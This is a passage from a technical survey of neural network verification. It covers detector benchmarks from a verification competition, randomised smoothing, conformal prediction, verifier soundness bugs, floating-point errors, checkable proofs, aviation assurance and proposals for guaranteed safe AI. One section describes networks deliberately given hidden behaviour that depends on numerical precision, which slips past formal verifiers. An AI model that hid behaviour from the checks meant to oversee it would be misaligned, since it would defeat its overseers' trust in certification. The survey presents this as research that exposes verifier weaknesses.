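| CCTSDB-YOLO | 39 | 2 | 11 | 28 |
| Collins Aerospace | 6 | 1.2 million | 0 | 6 |

The YOLOv2 benchmark comes from the α,β-CROWN team. To make verification simpler, they replaced the main part of YOLOv2 with a much smaller network, and they used adversarial training. Verifiers had five minutes per question on average. Vibecheck and NeuralSAT each proved 64 of the 72 properties and PyRAT proved 50. The deliberately basic SuperSimple proved only eight, so most of the questions were beyond a simple use of linear bounds. No tool found a counterexample to any of them, and the six that α,β-CROWN left open may be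 true or false. (The overview table in the competition report gives different sizes for this network, apparently copied from another benchmark. The figures here follow the benchmark's own description.)

A proof in this benchmark shows only that at least one of the 845 boxes still predicts the object with enough confidence. It applies to the network's raw outputs, before suppression. In the example with two people, the property would still hold after the change, because A and C predict their people with the same confidence as before, even though the final list would then miss both people. The property also allows any number of false objects, and its description gives a threshold for confidence but none for overlap.

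The CCTSDB benchmark uses a collection of Chinese traffic-sign photographs. Its two networks have about 100,000 parameters, and only two input values vary, so a verifier can split the input region into small pieces, as it can for the aircraft networks. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, PyRAT and NNV all solved every problem. In the 2025 competition, which Kaulen and colleagues describe, only two tools had done so.

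The Collins Aerospace benchmark has by far the largest inputs of the three. Its network has 1.8 million parameters, and verifiers had an hour per property. Four tools found counterexamples to all six properties, and NNV found counterexamples to two. Since all six properties were false, the benchmark did not test whether any verifier could prove a true property of a detector this size.

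## What guarantees can object detectors be given?

In the 2026 competition, verifiers proved properties of a much reduced YOLOv2, but only for the boxes it outputs before non-maximum suppression. For larger detectors, researchers usually accept weaker guarantees. The table compares the main kinds of weaker guarantee with a deterministic proof.

| Method | What the guarantee covers | For which inputs | How certain |
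|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic proof | The original network | Every input in the region | Certain, if the verifier is sound |
| Smoothing | A modified network that combines its outputs on many noisy copies | Every input within some distance | High confidence, often 95% |
| Conformal prediction | Boxes enlarged by a calibrated margin | New images like the calibration images | On average over images |
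| Random perturbation analysis | The original network | A set share of random perturbations, such as 99.9% | High confidence, such as 99.7% |

### Randomised smoothing

Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter developed randomised smoothing for classifiers in 2019. It adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, runs the network on many noisy copies of the image and returns the most common label. The certificate applies to this voting procedure, not to the original network. Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, give the certified L2 radius as

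r = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

where p is a lower bound on the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, and Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.75) is 0.67, so with σ = 0.25 and p = 0.75 the radius is 0.17.

The formula works because moving the image by a distance d moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by d/σ standard deviations. If d is small, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the vote can't change much. In the worst case, all the errors lie on the far side of a straight boundary and the image moves directly towards it. The winning label's share then falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), which stays above one half if d is less than r.

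In the small network at (0, 0), noise with σ = 0.25 leaves the label correct about 98% of the time. Φ⁻¹(0.98) is 2.05, so the certified radius is 0.25 × 2.05 = 0.51. The original network's nearest error is also 0.51 away in L2 distance. The two distances match because this network's errors lie almost exactly on one side of a straight line, which is the worst case for the formula.

For a real network, p must be estimated from a sample. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same label, p is at least 0.997 with 95% confidence, which gives a radius of 2.7σ. With 100 copies, the radius is at most 1.9σ. More noise also increases the radius, but the network then has to recognise noisier pictures, so developers usually train it on noisy images. The method needs only the network's outputs, so it can handle networks far too large for bound propagation.

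### Medians for boxes

In 2020, Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues proposed predicting a box's position by taking the median of each coordinate across noisy copies of the image. A majority vote doesn't work for coordinates because two noisy copies rarely give exactly the same ones, and a few extreme values can move an average a long way.

If an image changes by an L2 distance d, the new median of a coordinate must lie between the Φ(−d/σ) and Φ(d/σ) percentiles of its old values. For d = σ, these are the 16th and 84th percentiles. If the right edge of a box is at pixel 97 at the 16th percentile and pixel 104 at the 84th, no change of size σ or less can move the median edge outside that range. The ranges of all the edges give a lower bound on IoU, as they did with bound propagation.

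### A car that turns or moves

In *COMMIT*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) used median smoothing on 3D detectors that combine a camera with lidar, a laser sensor that returns a cloud of points. They asked whether a detector would always find the car ahead if that car turned or its distance changed. Such a change alters many pixels by a lot, so the L2 distance is far too large for smoothing alone, but the whole change depends on one number, the angle or the distance.

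They therefore divide the angles into steps of 0.1° and apply smoothing at each one. The certified radius only has to reach from one step to the next. The image and the point cloud get separate noise levels, σx and σp. If Mx and Mp are the largest gaps to the nearest step in each, the median confidence at any angle is at least the lowest value, over all the steps, of the percentile

Φ(−√(Mx²/σx² + Mp²/σp²))

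This is a grid search like DLV's, but in one dimension, so it can cover the full range. It also requires a bound on how much the inputs can change between two grid points. Huang, Li and colleagues assume that within a small enough step the change is never larger than at the ends, and support this with measurements rather than a proof.

They tested four detectors on scenes from the driving simulator CARLA, with 62 scenes for each type of change. The images were only 64 × 87 pixels. Each step used 1,000 noisy copies, or 600,000 for rotations of up to 30° in either direction. The overall confidence was 95%. In the table, the first figure is the share of scenes with a certified detection confidence of at least 0.8, and the second is the share with a certified IoU of at least 0.5. On unchanged scenes, every detector scored 100% on both.

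| Detector | Sensors | Rotation up to 10° | Rotation up to 30° | Distance 10–11 m | Distance 10–15 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | Camera | 75.8% / 0% | 75.8% / 0% | 64.5% / 41.9% | 27.4% / 0% |
| SECOND | Lidar | 0% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| CLOCs | Both | 88.7% / 100% | 50.0% / 53.2% | 67.7% / 79.0% | 61.3% / 48.4% |
| FocalsConv | Both | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 54.8% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

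Some of the zeros come from loose bounds and others from real failures. When Huang, Li and colleagues tried many angles up to 10° on the smoothed FocalsConv, its IoU never fell below 0.5, so that zero probably comes from a loose bound. With angles up to 15°, the same search found a failure in every scene. SECOND's zeros for confidence also reflect real failures, and smoothing made these more common. At up to 10°, the original version kept its confidence above 0.8 in 19% of scenes, and the smoothed version in none.

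They conclude that combining sensors makes detectors more robust. The CLOCs results support this for changes in position, but under a 30° rotation the camera-only MonoCon has a higher certified detection rate. Confidence and IoU are also certified separately. At 30°, CLOCs has certified confidence in 31 of the 62 scenes and certified IoU in 33, so as few as two scenes might have both.

### Boxes that cover the object at a chosen rate

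Conformal prediction adds a safety margin to a detector's predictions without changing the detector. Suppose someone has 99 labelled images with one object each. For each image, they measure how far the predicted box would have to grow on every side to cover the true one, then use the tenth-largest of these distances as the margin for new images. If a new image comes from the same source as the other 99, its distance is equally likely to hold any rank among the 100, so it has at most a 10% chance of needing a larger margin.

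*Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (Andéol, Mossina and colleagues, 2025) extended this idea to a complete detector. The method calibrates a confidence threshold, a margin for the boxes and a set of possible labels for each box. The threshold has to be calibrated first, because no margin can recover an object whose box the detector has discarded. The method computes two thresholds. It applies the more cautious one, which keeps more boxes, to new images and uses the other to calibrate the margin and the labels. This makes it possible to use the same calibration images at both stages and still prove that the average error on new images stays below the chosen level.

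The test used 5,000 everyday photographs from the MS-COCO collection, half for calibration and half for testing. The table shows the results for DETR, a transformer-based detector, with a total error limit of 10%. Measuring errors requires pairing each true object with a predicted box, and the results depend heavily on the pairing method.

| How objects are paired with boxes | Boxes per image | Growth in box width and height | Labels per box |
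|---|---|---|---|
| By a variant of IoU | 26.4 | 29.1 times | 46.8 |
| By position | 26.4 | 1.06 times | 44.3 |
| By label | 26.4 | 15.2 times | 1.04 |
| By position and label | 26.4 | 1.40 times | 8.7 |

A huge box or a list of 44 labels easily satisfies a guarantee but is useless. Pairing by position and label is the best compromise here, and it still leaves nearly nine possible labels per box. The figure of 1.06 also depends on a lenient measure of error, the share of an object's area that the box leaves uncovered. It rises to 1.58 when every object that isn't completely covered counts as an error.

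The measured errors stayed at or very near their limits, as the theory predicts. The method also worked with YOLOv8, a full-size detector, but with a 20% limit its boxes had to grow by a factor of 2.6 in width and height, while DETR's hardly grew. Calibration is done only once, and adjusting the boxes afterwards takes almost no time.

The guarantee covers missed objects, poorly placed boxes and wrong labels, but not false detections. Andéol and colleagues couldn't include false detections because their method needs a measure of error that never rises as the threshold loosens, and precision, the share of reported boxes that are correct, can rise or fall. The guarantee applies only on average across images. If 5% of the images show fog, a detector could fail on all of them and still meet a 5% limit. The guarantee also assumes that calibration and test images come from the same source. Andéol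 and colleagues acknowledge that this may not hold in their experiment, because the images came from the collection's validation set, which developers may have used to choose between models.

The guarantee doesn't hold for images altered by an attacker, because they no longer come from the same source as the calibration images, as the theorem requires. The boxes could be wrong on every altered image. Calibrating on attacked images would help only against attacks that produce similar images.

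### Random perturbations of one image

One can also calibrate on perturbations of a single image. Hashemi and colleagues do this for segmentation networks, which assign a class to every pixel and so have even more outputs than a detector. They draw 8,000 random perturbations from a region, run the network on each and record how far the outputs move. They take the second-largest movement as the limit. If more than one perturbation in 1,000 exceeded this limit, we would expect at least eight of the 8,000 to do so, and the chance of seeing no more than one is 0.3%. So with 99.7% confidence, at least 99.9% of random perturbations stay within the limit. A pixel counts as robust if its class can't change while the outputs stay within the limit.

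This gives loose limits when applied directly to networks with many outputs. Hashemi and colleagues therefore first approximate each output by a mixture of outputs from 4,000 other perturbations, and calibrate only the remaining error. The analysis took between 6 and 18 minutes on average for three networks with 5.5 to 14.8 million parameters, which label lungs, blood vessels in the eye and street scenes.

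On HRNetV2, a network for street scenes with 65.9 million parameters, the direct version took three and a half minutes and left less than 0.08% of the pixels undecided, averaged over 200 images. Two methods based on randomised smoothing had left 7–39% and 5–28% undecided at the same radii.

The comparison is much less impressive than it looks, because smoothing covers every perturbation within the radius, while the other method covers only random ones. The largest radius was 0.82 in L2 distance, on images with 6.3 million input values. If these values run from 0 to 1, a random perturbation of that size typically changes each one by less than a tenth of a grey level. An attacker could instead put the entire change into a few pixels. In the small network, errors fill 1/480 of the region of radius 0.4, so a guarantee that the label holds for 99% of random inputs would be true despite those errors.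 Hashemi and colleagues suggest using a version of conformal prediction that tolerates some change in the distribution, but leave this to future work.

### Keypoints on an aircraft

Deterministic proofs are still possible for perception tasks with a simpler output. Luo and Liu (2026), in *From Decoupled to Coupled*, verified a network that locates 23 fixed points, or keypoints, on a parked aircraft. A second program uses these to calculate the aircraft's position and orientation relative to the camera. The network has about 657,000 parameters and takes 64 × 64 pixel images. For each keypoint, it produces a heatmap whose brightest pixel gives the location.

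Earlier methods set a separate limit on the error of each keypoint, which rejects harmless combinations of errors. For example, if the average error of two keypoints must stay within 2 pixels, separate limits of 2 would rule out errors of 3 and −1, although their average is only 1. Luo and Liu use a joint limit on all the errors. They compute a set containing every heatmap the network could produce on the region, and a mixed-integer solver searches it for heatmaps whose peaks break the limit. If there are none, the network is robust. Otherwise the result is unknown, as with any relaxation.

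Using one yes-or-no variable per heatmap pixel would require about 94,000 variables. Discarding pixels that can't be the brightest reduces this to about 53 on average when the added objects don't touch the aircraft.

The perturbations were people, vehicles and other objects pasted into the photograph. The table gives the share of images verified among those on which the network was already accurate enough. The loosest tolerance allows errors of up to 10° in rotation and up to 4, 4 and 20 metres along the three axes.

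| Tolerance | One object beside the aircraft: separate limits | One object beside the aircraft: joint limit | Four objects overlapping it: joint limit | Four objects overlapping it: passed 100 random tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 47.5% | 99.5% | 51.6% | 100% |
| One half | 0% | 99.0% | 46.8% | 100% |
| One fifth | 0% | 71.6% | 20.9% | 89.0% |
| One tenth | 0% | 10.3% | 1.9% | 67.9% |

The joint limit is clearly better, but the rates drop sharply at the tighter tolerances. Average times ranged from about 10 seconds for one object beside the aircraft to about four minutes for four objects overlapping it. The region contains only the blends of the original photograph with one to four altered copies, so it includes a half-transparent person in the chosen spot but not the same person a metre to the left.

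### A growing or blurred fire

*veriFIRE* concerns an airborne system with two networks. One picks out parts of an infrared image that might show a fire, and the other, a classifier with 92,481 parameters, decides whether they do. *veriFIRE* verifies only the classifier, which takes two frames of 25 × 25 pixels. The tests inserted an artificial fire into the second frame.

One property requires that the classifier's confidence never fall below its starting value as the fire becomes up to twice as bright. Only the brightness varies, and α,β-CROWN settled all 2,011 cases within five minutes each on a single processor. It proved the property in 56% of cases and found a violation in the other 44%. A violation doesn't necessarily mean a missed fire, since the confidence may drop slightly and still be high enough for an alarm.

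The other property requires the system to still raise the alarm for any allowed position, brightness and amount of sensor blur. Here four numbers vary, and each case ran on a graphics processor for up to four hours. α,β-CROWN proved 548 cases (27%), found missed fires in 212 (11%) and ran out of time on 1,251 (62%). These results add up to 2,011 cases, but the description of the set-up gives only 1,698. On average, a proof took more than two hours and a counterexample took 44 seconds.

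The verifier could not handle the manufacturer's formula for blur, so the team trained a small network to imitate it. The proofs therefore depend on how accurately the network imitates the formula. On test data, the network's error was below the sensor's noise, but nobody has yet verified that this holds for all inputs.

### Patches

A sticker on a road sign changes a small part of the picture by a large amount, so a limit that allows only small changes to each pixel doesn't describe it well. Nakagawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Verification against Adversarial Patch Attacks via Group-Lasso Semidefinite Relaxation*, verify classifiers against this kind of change. They divide the image into fixed groups of pixels and let the attacker change at most k groups, each by an L2 distance of at most ε. Checking every choice of groups would take too long, so they use a relaxation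 that only limits the sum of the groups' L2 changes to kε. This method verified 91% of the images for an adversarially trained network, while earlier methods verified at most 70%.

This approach still needs a margin between classes, which a detector lacks. For detectors, Lébé and colleagues describe a defence that uses a second network to find and remove patches. It has no guarantee, and an attacker may be able to design a patch that the second network fails to detect.

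### How far has certification of detectors come?

Lébé and colleagues wrote in 2026 that certified defences for object detection were "still at an early stage". They noted that researchers had used Lipschitz limits to certify classifiers and segmentation networks, but not yet detectors. Their own detector, LipSSD, uses such limits but has no certificate. They measured accuracy by mean average precision, a standard score out of 100 that penalises both missed and false detections. On street scenes from the KITTI collection, an attack on the box positions with an L2 budget of 1 reduced an ordinary detector's score from 79.8 to 27.5, but reduced LipSSD's only from 76.8 to 70.4.

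On runway images, the same attack reduced LipSSD's score from 94.8 to 20.3, which is better than the ordinary detector's 1.6 but still very poor. On Pascal VOC, a more varied dataset, the constraint lowered the score on unaltered images from 78.7 to 56.6. It also roughly doubled training time, but it does not slow the detector in use. Transformer-based detectors such as DETR are harder to constrain this way, because limiting the Lipschitz constant of attention is still an open problem.

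The judgement is fair for deterministic proofs against every small change to the pixels. The detectors in the competition that had such proofs were small or had only two varying inputs, and the keypoint and wildfire networks have fewer than a million parameters. Probabilistic guarantees exist for larger detectors. Conformal prediction works on YOLOv8 and DETR without modification, though its guarantee doesn't hold against an attacker. Smoothing has certified leading 3D detectors only for one simulated car that turns or changes its distance.

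## What can still go wrong after a network has been verified?

A verified network can still be unsafe. The verifier may have a bug, or its proof may assume exact arithmetic while the deployed network rounds its numbers. A correct proof can also cover the wrong property, such as stability under faint noise when the real danger is fog.

### False proofs that nothing contradicts

A false proof can go unnoticed until somebody finds a counterexample. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes a case from the 2023 competition. The verifier Marabou reported proofs for the whole vision transformer benchmark, and no other tool could find a counterexample to any of them. Marabou's results later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver.

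Zhou and colleagues built a test in which the right answers are known by planting errors in 26 small networks, which take inputs of 10 to 75 numbers. For each network they chose ten inputs and, near the edge of the region around each one, a point that the network should misclassify. They then trained the network to get these points wrong and to resist attacks everywhere else, two aims that conflict. They kept the planted errors slight, because a badly misclassified point is easier for an attack to find. In the two networks they examined closely, the planted points were on average less than 0.001 from a correctly classified point, while the regions had radii of 0.5 and 0.2.

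They then attacked every region with AutoAttack and with PGD from 1,000 starting points, and kept the 206 planted errors in regions where neither attack found an error. Any proof that one of these regions is robust is false, because the region contains a planted error.

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both failed on two networks with average pooling, a layer that replaces each small patch of values with its mean. When they split on neurons, each tool "proved" all ten false properties of these networks. The cause was a bug in the library that both tools use to compute bounds. Its code was correct only if the patches didn't overlap, and it gave wrong bounds without a warning if they did. The developers have since fixed it. The case also shows that agreement between two verifiers is weak evidence if they share code.

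The 2023 version of Marabou reported proofs of 29 false properties, for reasons that are still unknown. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou reported none, though neither could handle the transformers in the test. PyRAT was also more conservative. On one network design it proved 25% of the ordinary properties, against 45% for the 2024 version of Marabou, so there were fewer chances for a false proof.

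### Wrong answers in the competition

The organisers of the 2025 competition counted incorrect results in two ways. They first accepted a counterexample only if it violated the property exactly, and then did a second count that also accepted counterexamples that came within 0.000001 of violating it.

| Tool | Incorrect results, no tolerance | Incorrect results, tolerance of 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
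| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |

These counts, from Kaulen and colleagues, include both missing counterexamples and false proofs, but the increases come entirely from false proofs. CORA's accepted proofs fell from 926 to 908, which matches its 18 additional errors, and the drops for the other four tools also match their additional errors.

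Some of these proofs may have been correct. For the small network from the first section and a radius of 0.3749999, the lowest margin in the region is 3 − 8·0.3749999 = 0.0000008, which is positive, so a proof of robustness is correct. But with a tolerance of 0.000001, the corner of the region also counts as a valid counterexample. The organisers had considered a tolerance because some counterexamples worked on one machine and failed on another.

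SobolBox accounts for most of the errors in both counts. It samples points spread evenly through the region, refines the most extreme ones, and reports that the property holds if it finds no violation. The competition scored these failed attacks as proofs, although SobolBox's developer describes the verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound".

In 2026 the organisers tightened the rule. Ladner and colleagues explain that a counterexample's input must now lie exactly within the specified region, and that the organisers run the network on it with one fixed version of the software. If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is valid and overrules any tool that reported a proof. If the output is within 0.0001 of a violation, the tool that found the counterexample still gets full points, but the organisers can't use the result to penalise another tool's proof.

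Under this rule Agate, an early prototype by a single developer, had 955 incorrect results. NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum 58, SuperSimple 14, ACT 10, SobolBox 2, and CORA and α,β-CROWN 1 each. Vibecheck and PyRAT had none. These counts aren't comparable with those from 2025, since the benchmarks and the rule both changed. This year's counts are also probably too low, because the organisers usually learn of a false proof only when another tool finds a counterexample.

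### Exact proofs about rounded computations

Most networks run on 32-bit numbers, which hold about seven significant digits. The computer rounds after every operation, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. With seven digits, 1,000,000 + 0.4 rounds to 1,000,000, and adding another 0.4 gives 1,000,000 again. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 1,000,000 + 0.8 rounds to 1,000,001.

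Rounding can also break a property that clearly holds in exact arithmetic. The function x/(1 + |x|), which some networks use in place of the ReLU, never decreases as x grows. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) shows that the 32-bit version sometimes decreases. At x = 15 it returns 0.9375, but at a slightly larger x it returns 0.93749994.

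Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that floating-point rounding errors can invalidate certificates by finding inputs to a trained network that refuted a complete verifier's robustness claims. Some verifiers now account for rounding in their own calculations, but Szász and colleagues argue that this isn't enough. Such a verifier correctly bounds the output that the network would have in exact arithmetic, but the deployed network may produce a different output, depending on the hardware, the software and even the number of images it processes at once.

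Szász and colleagues gave a digit classifier hidden behaviour that appears only at a certain numerical precision or order of addition. On one graphics processor, an altered network labelled 98.11% of the test images correctly when it processed ten at a time and 0.11% when it processed them singly. They tested eight verifiers, including β-CROWN, on five such networks, and every verifier missed the hidden behaviour in at least two. They suggest that a verifier could be sound for a deployed network if it followed that network's exact precision, rounding and order of operations, which is possible only if these never vary in deployment.

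These networks were built by an attacker who controls the weights. The danger seems much smaller for a network trained in good faith. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, examined a certifier that has formally verified code, computes with exact fractions and uses a Lipschitz constant. Murray found false certificates, but only for radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. A search around ordinary test images found none at the usual L2 radii of 0.141 to 0.3.

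Murray then altered the weights to magnify the rounding errors. The digit classifier's accuracy hardly changed, from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. For 24 of these, the search now found a nearby image that the network classified differently. For a network trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, the search refuted 7.9% of the certificates. A Lipschitz certifier also has an advantage here because its pessimistic bounds usually leave some room for rounding, whereas a complete verifier can certify a region that ends just short of a misclassified input, which leaves almost none.

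Murray proposes requiring a larger margin. The usual check is that the margin exceeds K·ε, where K is the network's Lipschitz constant. The new check adds an allowance for the largest effect rounding could have anywhere in the region. It rejected every certificate that the search had refuted and still took only milliseconds per input. The loss in certified accuracy was small for every network except the one trained on CIFAR-10, and extra measurements before deployment recovered most of that loss.

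Another approach is to verify the program code that runs the network, including its rounding. General software verifiers can't yet do this reliably. Manino and colleagues tested eight of them on 912 pieces of neural network code with known correct verdicts. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict in 11% of cases and a wrong one in 3%, and they did poorly on anything larger than a single layer.

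### Proofs that a separate program can check

*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) explains that proving a verifier correct is usually infeasible because verifiers are complex programs optimised for speed. Instead, the verifier can write out its proof for a much simpler program to check. A bug in the verifier then does no harm as long as the checker catches the bad proof.

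The written proof that the small network is robust at radius 0.35 has two cases, h1 on and h1 off. When h1 is on, the margin is 3 − 3·x1 − 5·x2. Multiplying x1 ≤ 0.35 by 3 and x2 ≤ 0.35 by 5 and adding the results gives 3·x1 + 5·x2 ≤ 2.8, so the margin is at least 0.2. The case with h1 off works the same way.

The verifier may have to search for a long time to find the right split and multipliers. The checker only multiplies and adds, which it can do with exact fractions. Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution.

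Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) built *PICID*, a verifier that writes proofs of this kind in a standard format that an existing independent checker can read. Over 99% of the proofs that the checker finished checking were valid. The rest came from numerically unstable problems. In one of these, PICID wrongly reported that no counterexample existed, and a gap in its proof marked the cases where the mistake could be.

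This reliability makes verification much slower. With a limit of 90 minutes per question, PICID proved 110 properties of the ACAS Xu aircraft networks. The checker confirmed 98 of them and ran out of time or memory on 11. Verification took 10 minutes on average, and checking took 17. NeuralSAT proved 135 of the properties and was about eight times faster, but its own checker confirmed only 58 of its proofs. PICID is slower partly because it doesn't use the fast bound propagation that leading verifiers depend on. That method is harder to turn into a detailed proof. The largest networks in the test had 1,024 neurons.

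Checking is slow partly because proofs are large. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) presents methods for removing facts that the verifier derived but the proof doesn't need. The best method made proofs 37–82% smaller and cut checking time by 30–88%, but verification took 7–20% longer.

PICID's proofs don't cover the simplification it applies to each problem before it starts. They are also about exact arithmetic, so a valid proof may not hold for the rounded network. The checker could have bugs too, though it is far smaller than the verifier. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes the first checker for neural network proofs to be proved correct itself, but according to Isac and colleagues it lacks basic optimisations and can handle only small networks. The competition's organisers hope to eventually require checkable proofs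 from every tool.

### Regions that leave out the likely changes

Even if the proof is correct and the rounding harmless, the verified region may be a poor match for the inputs the network will receive. If a black-and-white digit moves one pixel to the side, some pixels at its edge change from black to white. The L∞ distance between the two images is 1, the largest possible, although a person would barely notice the change. Rotation, fog and a new object in the scene also change many pixels by a lot, so a small box around the original image contains none of the resulting images.

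One can instead verify a range of angles or distances, as Huang, Li and colleagues did for a simulated car, but such ranges can be extremely small. The competition benchmark MetaRoom tests whether a classifier still recognises indoor objects after the camera moves. Kaulen and colleagues cite a shift of 0.01 millimetres and a turn of 0.00025 degrees as examples of these movements. Another benchmark puts an image-generating network in front of a digit classifier, so the region to be verified contains slanted versions of a digit. A proof then covers only the slanted digits the generator can produce.

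A region can also be too large. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.5, every region contains the same plain grey image, because any pixel can move to 0.5. A network can't be robust around both a 3 and an 8 at that radius, since it would have to give the grey image both labels. Regions can be too large at smaller radii as well. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues altered handwritten digits within regions where a network was certifiably robust. People gave some of the altered digits a new label, but the network's certified robustness caused the error of keeping the old one. Huang and colleagues ruled this out by assuming that a person would give every point in a region the same label.

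### Certificates for inputs that nobody has tested

Each certificate covers only one image and those close to it, but a large set of certificates supports a statistical estimate for new images. α,β-CROWN certified 66% of 10,000 test images for one of the CIFAR-10 networks in the 2026 competition, so it should certify about 66% of new photographs from the same source, give or take a percentage point. The estimate doesn't identify which ones. A system could also certify each new input as it arrives. Murray's check is probably fast enough for this, but a search that takes minutes isn't.

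In *Get Global Guarantees*, Mu and Lim (2025) look for a single figure that describes the whole network. The natural candidate is the probability that a random input is classified correctly and has no adversarial example nearby. Attacks give an upper bound on this probability and certificates give a lower bound, but Mu and Lim note that the gap between the two often stays large. Other researchers require only that adversarial examples make up less than a chosen proportion of each region. Checking this from samples requires a second threshold, for the acceptable risk that the sample is misleading, and the result becomes hard to interpret.

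Their own measure, tower robustness, uses a hypothesis test to bound the probability of failure. The name comes from the tower law of probability, under which averaging over the perturbations of each image, and then over the images, gives the same result as one overall average. In a simple test of this kind, 10,000 random images each receive one random perturbation. If the network labels all of them correctly, its overall failure rate is below 0.03% with 95% confidence.

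A guarantee like this extends to new inputs if they come from the same source as the sample. But it does not cover the worst case, since every image can have an adversarial example near it even when the average failure rate is very low.

### Networks whose required behaviour can be written down

The choice of property is easier when engineers can state what the network should do, as they can for the ACAS Xu networks.

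Kaulen and colleagues describe several others. The cersyve benchmark has nine control tasks, each with two to six numbers describing the state of the system. A network marks some states as safe. For every state within set limits, the verifier must prove that if the state is marked safe, it obeys the safety constraints and the controller never takes the system from it to a state that isn't marked safe. Together these properties keep the system safe indefinitely, and they don't involve test images. In a benchmark on power grids, a network predicts how to run the grid, and the properties come from physics and the equipment's ratings. For example, the power entering and leaving each point must balance, and no line may carry more than its limit, apart from a small tolerance.

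Even so, such a proof is only as good as the equations behind it. In the drone stability benchmark, a small network approximates the drone's real dynamics, so the proof depends on how accurate that approximation is, just as the proof for the wildfire system depended on how accurately the blur was modeled.

### Evidence for aviation regulators

This matters especially in aviation, because a manufacturer needs approval before it can use a safety-critical function. In 2023 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace published *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance*. The study examined how formal proofs could contribute to learning assurance, EASA's term for evidence that a developer has built and trained a model properly.

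A benchmark that Collins Aerospace contributed to the competition shows what such proofs might cover. Its networks estimate the remaining useful life of a mechanical part from a series of sensor readings. There are three types of property:

- Robustness: the estimate stays stable when 2 to 16 of the readings change by 5–40%.
- Monotonicity: the estimate moves in the right direction when readings shift steadily by 5–20%.
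- If-then rules: when the readings lie in given ranges, the estimate lies in an expected range.

The first two apply only around particular test points. The last can cover much wider ranges and is closest to an ordinary engineering requirement.

In November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on its first regulatory proposal for trustworthy AI in aviation. The proposal builds on guidance that applicants should also provide evidence about the training data, the conditions in which the system will operate, and the people who will work with it. A proof of robustness can therefore support an application for approval, but it can't replace this other evidence.

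### Guarantees for whole AI systems

David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed a far more ambitious use of proof in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They want developers to give quantitative safety guarantees for powerful AI systems. Their framework has three parts. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or a bound on the probability that it doesn't.

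Robustness verification is a very simple case of checking a system against a world model and a specification. The world model is the claim that inputs will stay within the region, and the specification is that the label won't change. Although both are easy to write down, they often fail to match what people want from the network.

Critics doubt that anyone can write down an adequate model and specification for an AI system that acts in the world. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), argues that a proof is about symbols and applies to the physical world only as far as the model behind it is accurate. Engineers have good models of a bridge or an aircraft in flight, but nobody has a comparable model of how a person will react to advice or how a new molecule will affect the body. Nor can anyone measure the current state of the world in enough detail. Writing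 the specification is just as hard, since "cause no harm" has no agreed mathematical definition.

Proponents reply that the framework doesn't need a complete or certain model. A world model can include its own uncertainty, and the guarantee then becomes a limit on the probability of harm. A specification can rule out particular disasters without capturing everything people value. Proponents also suggest starting with restricted tasks, such as running a power grid, where good models already exist. They expect AI to do much of the work of writing models and proofs, while people review the results.

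The last part of this reply already has some support. Murray developed the theory of rounding errors and its machine-checked proofs with Claude Code and ChatGPT. Murray's own task was to audit the definitions, axioms and main theorem statements, because a proof checker can't verify that these express what the author meant. One expert can do this for a theorem about rounding, but critics doubt that anyone could do it for a world model that includes people.
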